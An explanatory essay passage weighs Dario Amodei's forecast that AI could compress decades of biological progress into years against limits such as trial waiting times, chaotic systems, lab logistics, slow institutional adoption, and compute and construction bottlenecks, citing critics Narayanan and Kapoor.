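Clinical trials are hard to shorten because researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. If a drug is meant to prevent deaths over five years, a trial that measures those deaths directly takes at least five years. But Amodei argues that much of the delay occurs because most new drugs barely work. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. That is about 64 patients per group if d is 0.5 and 1,600 if d is 0.1.

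A more capable AI could therefore speed up trials by designing better drugs. Amodei notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks they could arguably have done so in about two. He also hopes better experiments on cells and animals would reduce the number of attempts in people. Drugs against ageing would be particularly hard to test, because their effects take decades to appear. Researchers would need an early measurement that reliably predicted those effects, and confirming its reliability could take a long time.

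In chaotic systems, small errors grow so quickly that extra intelligence does little to extend predictions. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Making the starting measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. Amodei accepts that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers do now. But an AI that could intervene in a chaotic system would not always need a long forecast, because it could keep measuring the system and correcting its actions.

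Much of the delay in ordinary laboratory work comes before and after the experiment, when people order materials, prepare samples and organise results. R&D World reported in 2026 on a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science research group, in which 54% of respondents said that teams working on regulatory documents benefited from AI. Only 13% saw value in automating scientific workflows and experiments, and 1% reported value in the laboratory itself.

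Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, told R&D World that about a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate fully, and that another third suit outside contractors. The rest are one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automating them. Better robots could lower that cost. Benchling sells software for this work, so Singhal has an interest in how people see the problem. For now, its AI system designs an experiment and then pauses until a person has carried it out.

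### Decades of biology in a few years?

Amodei discusses limits besides physical experiments. Laws and customs slow change, sometimes for good reason, and physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help when other factors limit a project. He expects AI to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals.

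Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The formula implies that compressing 100 years into ten is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time that research takes now. Compressing them into one year would require no more than a hundredth. He is very sceptical of that faster rate, because experiments and equipment take time to design and almost never work perfectly the first time.

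His main evidence is that a few major discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that the same few people often make them. He thinks people could have made many of these discoveries sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Some of that time went on experiments, such as the one in 2007 that showed CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, so we can't tell from this history how much sooner better thinking would have produced the tool.

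Some critics think his forecast is too cautious, because he seems to assume that AI will stay only somewhat more capable than the best scientists for the whole period. A much more capable AI might need far fewer tests, though it would still have to wait for any that remained.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slower change. In April 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will take decades to unfold because people and institutions have to adapt to it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that a tool can do well in tests and still fail in use.

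One of their examples is software sold by the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Testing the software on real patients exposed a mistake in how its developers had used recorded data.

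If a new treatment takes five years to develop and another ten to reach most patients, cutting development to ten months would reduce the total only from 15 years to about 11. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI seems to spread faster than it does because companies can give existing users a new model immediately, but people take much longer to change how they work.

Amodei agrees that adoption takes time but expects it to take much less. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he predicted that AI would spread "much faster than previous technologies have, but not infinitely fast". He said that large companies were adopting Anthropic's coding tool unusually quickly, but still months behind individual programmers, partly because of legal and security checks. Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the models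 are not good enough. He argued that companies go to great trouble to hire people, and that an AI should be easier to bring in because it can read a firm's records in minutes.

Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, because he thinks AI is advancing far faster than governments can respond. This gap is a reason to worry about the speed of AI, but it also supports the view that institutions will delay some of its benefits.

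### Why AI research may face a different limit

AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. To find out whether a change to a training method helps, they can train a small model and have a program score it. They don't have to grow cells, wait for patients, or check whether a simulation matches the physical world.

Suppose an AI project needs 30 months of human thinking and 30 tests in sequence, each taking a day. People would need about 31 months. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster would need about one month, so it would finish about 30 times sooner. If each test took a month, it would finish only about twice as fast as people. If ten of the tests were month-long training runs and the rest still took a day each, the AI would need nearly 11 months, compared with about 41 for people.

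Companies are already automating some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's staff used to copy short pieces of code from chatbots into text editors, whereas newer agents can write and edit entire files. Amodei told Patel he was very confident about AI's progress on tasks a computer can check, such as programming, but slightly less certain about tasks it cannot easily check, such as discovering CRISPR. He also warned that the share of code written by AI is a weak measure of productivity.

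AI research still depends on the physical world in other ways. The largest training runs take weeks or months, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The supply of chips and electricity limits how many large runs a company can do at once, and increasing that supply means building factories, data centres and power stations. An AI could reduce the need for new construction by finding more efficient training methods, but it could not speed up construction just by thinking faster.

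Developers also cannot fully determine whether a new model is better at physical work by testing it inside a data centre, so they would have to try it in a laboratory. A better model might let medical researchers find a drug with fewer experiments, but they would still have to give the drug to patients and wait to see whether it worked.
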